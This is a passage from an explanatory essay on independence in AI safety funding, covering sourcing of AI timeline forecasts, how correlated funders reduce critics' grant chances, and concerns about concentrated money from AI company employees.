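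Individuals can help by saying where their forecasts come from. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* gives sample statements for people who have put their own numbers into the biological anchors model, people who trust Cotra, and people who don't know whom to trust. This takes little effort and would stop readers from counting repetitions of one forecast as independent forecasts.

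More donors would improve critics' chances of funding only if the donors' judgements differ. If a sceptic has a 5 per cent chance of a grant from each of three funders who judge independently, the chance of getting at least one is 1 − 0.95^3, or about 14 per cent. If all three rely on the same advisers and reject the same people, the chance is still 5 per cent.

Organisations that refuse the largest funder's money can also make other groups more dependent on it. Habryka pointed out that METR and the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, had mostly tried to avoid Open Philanthropy's grants because of conflicts of interest. They instead took much of the money available from other donors, leaving less for other groups.

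In 2026, Manifund, a charity funding platform, ran an essay prize on how to manage a coming "torrent" of money from employees of Anthropic and OpenAI and from the new OpenAI foundation. Much of it may come from people who share a background, friends and financial interests. A forum post that year predicted that if this becomes a problem, wealth from Anthropic will supply more than 40 per cent of funding for AI safety non-profits within five years, and groups that recommend binding limits on AI companies will grow more slowly than the rest. The author was unsure how many safeguards already existed, and noted that governments and older foundations had also begun to fund the field. Their money may do more for independence than a larger sum from AI company employees, because a critic of those companies could apply for it without asking the companies' staff for money.
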